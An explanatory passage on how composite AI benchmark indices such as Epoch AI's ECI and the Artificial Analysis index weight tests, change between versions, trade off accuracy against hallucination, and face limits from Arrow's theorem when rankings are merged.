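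Krakauer split the models by period instead. On four tests, the first component's share was 92% for models released from March 2023 to March 2024 and 64% for those released after September 2024, when developers began to train models to reason at length. The second figure comes from only four models, so it is only weak evidence that models have become more specialised.

The ECI has the same difficulty with close rivals. Epoch AI lists these scores, among others:

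| Model | Released | ECI | Interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | November 2024 | 129.3 | 127.0 to 133.3 |
| Muse Spark | April 2026 | 154.6 | 151.1 to 162.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 156.3 | 153.5 to 163.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 158.6 | 156.4 to 165.9 |

All three models from April 2026 are clearly stronger than GPT-4o, but their order is much less certain. The overlap between their intervals probably exaggerates this uncertainty, because all three intervals extend further above the score than below it, which suggests that they share some of the same error. Even so, the gap between GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 is only 2.3 points, smaller than the distance from Claude Opus 4.7's score to the bottom of its interval.

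### Hallucination rates

Some abilities hardly follow the overall score at all. AA-Omniscience, part of the Artificial Analysis index, asks 3,000 factual questions and lets a model say that it doesn't know. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that the model didn't get right:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (all questions − correct answers)

In October and November 2026, Artificial Analysis published these rates for four leading models:

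| Model | Index score | Hallucination rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 62 | 59% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50 | 4% |

Of the four models, the one with the highest index score guesses most often and the one with the lowest guesses least. In five of the six pairs, the model with the higher index score also has the higher hallucination rate. Four models are too few to show that stronger models generally guess more, but a buyer who wants a model that admits ignorance would choose badly here by picking the one with the highest index score.

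This ability makes up 5% of the index. GPT-6.2 Astra trails Gemini 4 Argon by 55 points on it, but that lowers Astra's total by only 2.75 points relative to Argon's, and its higher scores elsewhere in the index more than offset the difference.

A low rate isn't enough by itself, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. Even within this one test, someone has to decide how to weigh knowledge against caution. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, an article on the January update, gives figures for two older models. For every 100 questions, they work out roughly as follows:

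| | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right | 54 | 43 |
| Wrong | 40 | 33 |
| Declined or otherwise not right | 6 | 24 |
| Hallucination rate | 88% | 58% |
| Published score (right minus wrong) | 13 | 10 |
| Two parts accuracy, one part avoiding guesses | 40 | 43 |

Gemini 3 Pro ranks first if each wrong answer cancels a right one. Claude Opus 4.5 ranks first under the formula in the last row, which uses the proportions in the current index. Someone who checks every answer might prefer Gemini's extra knowledge, but a pharmacist in a hurry might prefer the model that more often declines to answer when it lacks the knowledge.

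### The Artificial Analysis index in 2026

In version 5.0.1, the current one, Artificial Analysis gives four categories equal weight:

| Category | Tests and their share of the whole index |
| --- | --- |
| Knowledge work (25%) | AA-Briefcase 15%, AutomationBench-AA 5%, GDP.pdf 5% |
| Coding (25%) | FrontierCode 2.0 15%, Terminal-Bench 4.0 10% |
| Science (25%) | Terminal-Bench-Science 15%, CritPt v2 10% |
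| General (25%) | AA-Omniscience 15% (accuracy 10%, avoiding guesses 5%), HLE-Diamond 10% |

FrontierCode tests models on making changes to open-source software, and Terminal-Bench-Science tests them on scientific tasks at a command line. Most scores are already percentages, but AA-Briefcase produces an Elo score. Artificial Analysis converts this to a percentage by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000, so an Elo of 1,500 counts as 50%. AA-Briefcase has a 15% weight in the index, so a gain of 100 Elo points adds 0.75 points to the index.

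The index looked very different in January:

| Version | In use in 2026 | Main changes | Category weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4.0 | January to June | Added GDPval-AA, AA-Omniscience and CritPt. Removed MMLU-Pro, LiveCodeBench and AIME 2025 | 25% each |
| 4.1 | June to August | Harder versions of three agent tests. Removed IFBench as saturated | Agents 34%, coding 24%, science 24%, general 18% |
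| 4.1.1 | August to September | New LLM judges for three tests, and an update to τ³-Banking | Unchanged |
| 4.2 | September | Added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf. Removed GPQA Diamond | Agents 30%, general 30%, coding 20%, science 20% |
| 4.3 | September | Terminal-Bench 4.0 replaced 2.1, and AutomationBench-AA replaced τ³-Banking | Unchanged |
| 4.3.1 and 4.3.2 | September to October | New judges and a new formula for Elo scores | Unchanged |
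| 5.0 | October to November | Added FrontierCode, Terminal-Bench-Science and HLE-Diamond. New version of CritPt. Removed GDPval-AA, SciCode, AA-LCR and Humanity's Last Exam | 25% each |
| 5.0.1 | Since November | Regraded CritPt v2 | Unchanged |

None of the ten tests in version 4.0 remains in its original form. Artificial Analysis made the changes because several tests had become too easy and it wanted more realistic tasks and more private questions. In version 4.3, tests with private questions or answers made up 45% of the index, more than twice their share in version 4.1.

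The drawback is that scores from different versions aren't comparable. Raschka, who maintains a gallery of language-model designs, therefore stores the version and date with every score. According to The Decoder's report on the launch, the top score fell from 73 to 50 when version 4.0 replaced version 3, although no model had become worse.

The gaps between models change as well. In May, Ai2 gave GPT-5.5 a score of 60 and Gemini 3.1 Pro a score of 57, both from version 4.0. In June, under version 4.1, Artificial Analysis gave them 55 and 46, a gap of nine points instead of three.

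Removing IFBench explains almost none of that. Gemini led GPT-5.5 on it by only 1.2 points, so even with a tenth of the total weight, the test would have gained Gemini about 0.1 index points. The agent tests are a more likely cause, because Artificial Analysis replaced three of them with harder versions that together made up half of the new index.

GPT-6 Astra's improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol also depended on the version. OODA Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* reproduces an early verdict from Artificial Analysis of "similar performance". Artificial Analysis reported a four-point gain under version 4.2 and, days later, a six-point gain under version 4.3. The two tests new in version 4.3 account for about 2.4 of those six points.

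The largest change was between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which both scored 53 under version 4.3. Artificial Analysis noted that Claude Fable 5.1 was stronger in AA-Briefcase and scientific coding, and GPT-6 Astra in Terminal-Bench and AutomationBench-AA. By the end of October, under version 5.0, GPT-6 Astra had 57 points and Claude Fable 5.1 had 49.

A new model can also have a higher total score than its predecessor but do worse on some tasks. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 Elo points lower than GPT-5.6 Sol on GDPval-AA and also did worse on the presentation of its documents. Someone who used GPT-5.6 Sol mainly to prepare polished reports might have found the upgrade disappointing.

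### How weights decide the order

Two sets of weights that Artificial Analysis used in 2026 are enough to reverse a pair of models. Suppose Models A and B have these category scores:

| | Agents | Coding | Science | General | Equal weights (4.0) | 34/24/24/18 (4.1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 48 | 50 | 40 | 62 | 50.0 | 49.1 |
| Model B | 60 | 50 | 40 | 46 | 49.0 | 50.3 |

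Model A leads by one point with equal weights, but Model B leads by 1.2 points with the June weights. Both sets of weights are reasonable, because equal weights avoid favouring any category and the June weights reflect the growing use of agents.

The models differ in only two categories, so which one ranks higher depends on the ratio of those categories' weights. Model B scores 12 points higher in the agents category and 16 points lower in the general category. It leads whenever the agents weight is more than 16/12, or about 1.33, times the general weight. The ratio of the two weights was 1 in version 4.0 and 1.89 in version 4.1.

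If one model beats another in every category, it will have the higher total however the categories are weighted. Category scores let readers check for this and spot models with uneven results. Mistral Large 4, for example, has a total of 26 in Raschka's gallery, but scores about 41 for knowledge work and 13 for science. For a company that needs help with office work, the total understates the model's ability.

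The ECI's weights are calculated from the data, but people still choose the benchmarks, and adding more coding tests would give coding more influence. Artificial Analysis prevents this by fixing the weight of each category, so a new coding test has to share coding's 25% with the existing ones.

### What Arrow's theorem implies

Someone who distrusts weights might prefer to ignore the scores and merge only the rankings from each test. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this has limits. Suppose at least two tests each rank at least three models, and a rule has to merge any possible set of such rankings into one consistent ranking. No rule can then meet all three of these conditions:

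- If every test ranks A above B, the merged ranking does too.
- The merged order of A and B depends only on how each test orders those two models.
- No single test always dictates the merged ranking.

Averaging the ranks, for example, breaks the second condition. Suppose Model A beats Model B on three tests and loses to it on two, so A has the better average rank. Then Model C is added, and it comes last on the first three tests and between B and A on the other two. B now has the better average rank, although neither A's nor B's test results have changed.

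| | Average rank before C | Average rank after C |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Model B | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Model C | – | 2.6 |

Model B has moved ahead of Model A, although neither has taken a new test and C is worse than both on average.

The theorem shows that every rule must break a condition for some possible set of rankings, but that set may never occur in practice. It doesn't imply that merged rankings are worthless or equally arbitrary. If all the tests agree, merging their rankings is easy. Problems are most likely among closely matched models, which tests often rank in different orders.

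A weighted average of scores avoids the problem because it uses how far apart the models are as well as their order. If the tests and weights are fixed, a third model can't change the totals for A and B. But the scores need a common unit. The economist Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that Arrow's result still applies to numerical scores unless they can be compared with one another. A composite index therefore rests on an assumption that can't be proved mathematically. If it gives Terminal-Bench and AA-Omniscience equal weight, for instance, it assumes that ten points on Terminal-Bench (about seven of its 66 tasks) are worth the same as ten points of accuracy on AA-Omniscience (300 questions).

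A model's total can still depend on other models when a component score is relative. Its Elo score in AA-Briefcase, for example, depends partly on which other models Artificial Analysis has compared it with. Artificial Analysis therefore freezes the Elo value it uses in the index when it adds a model, so models added later can't change that model's total. Epoch AI instead recalculates all ECI scores together, so a model's ECI may shift slightly when new results come in for other models.
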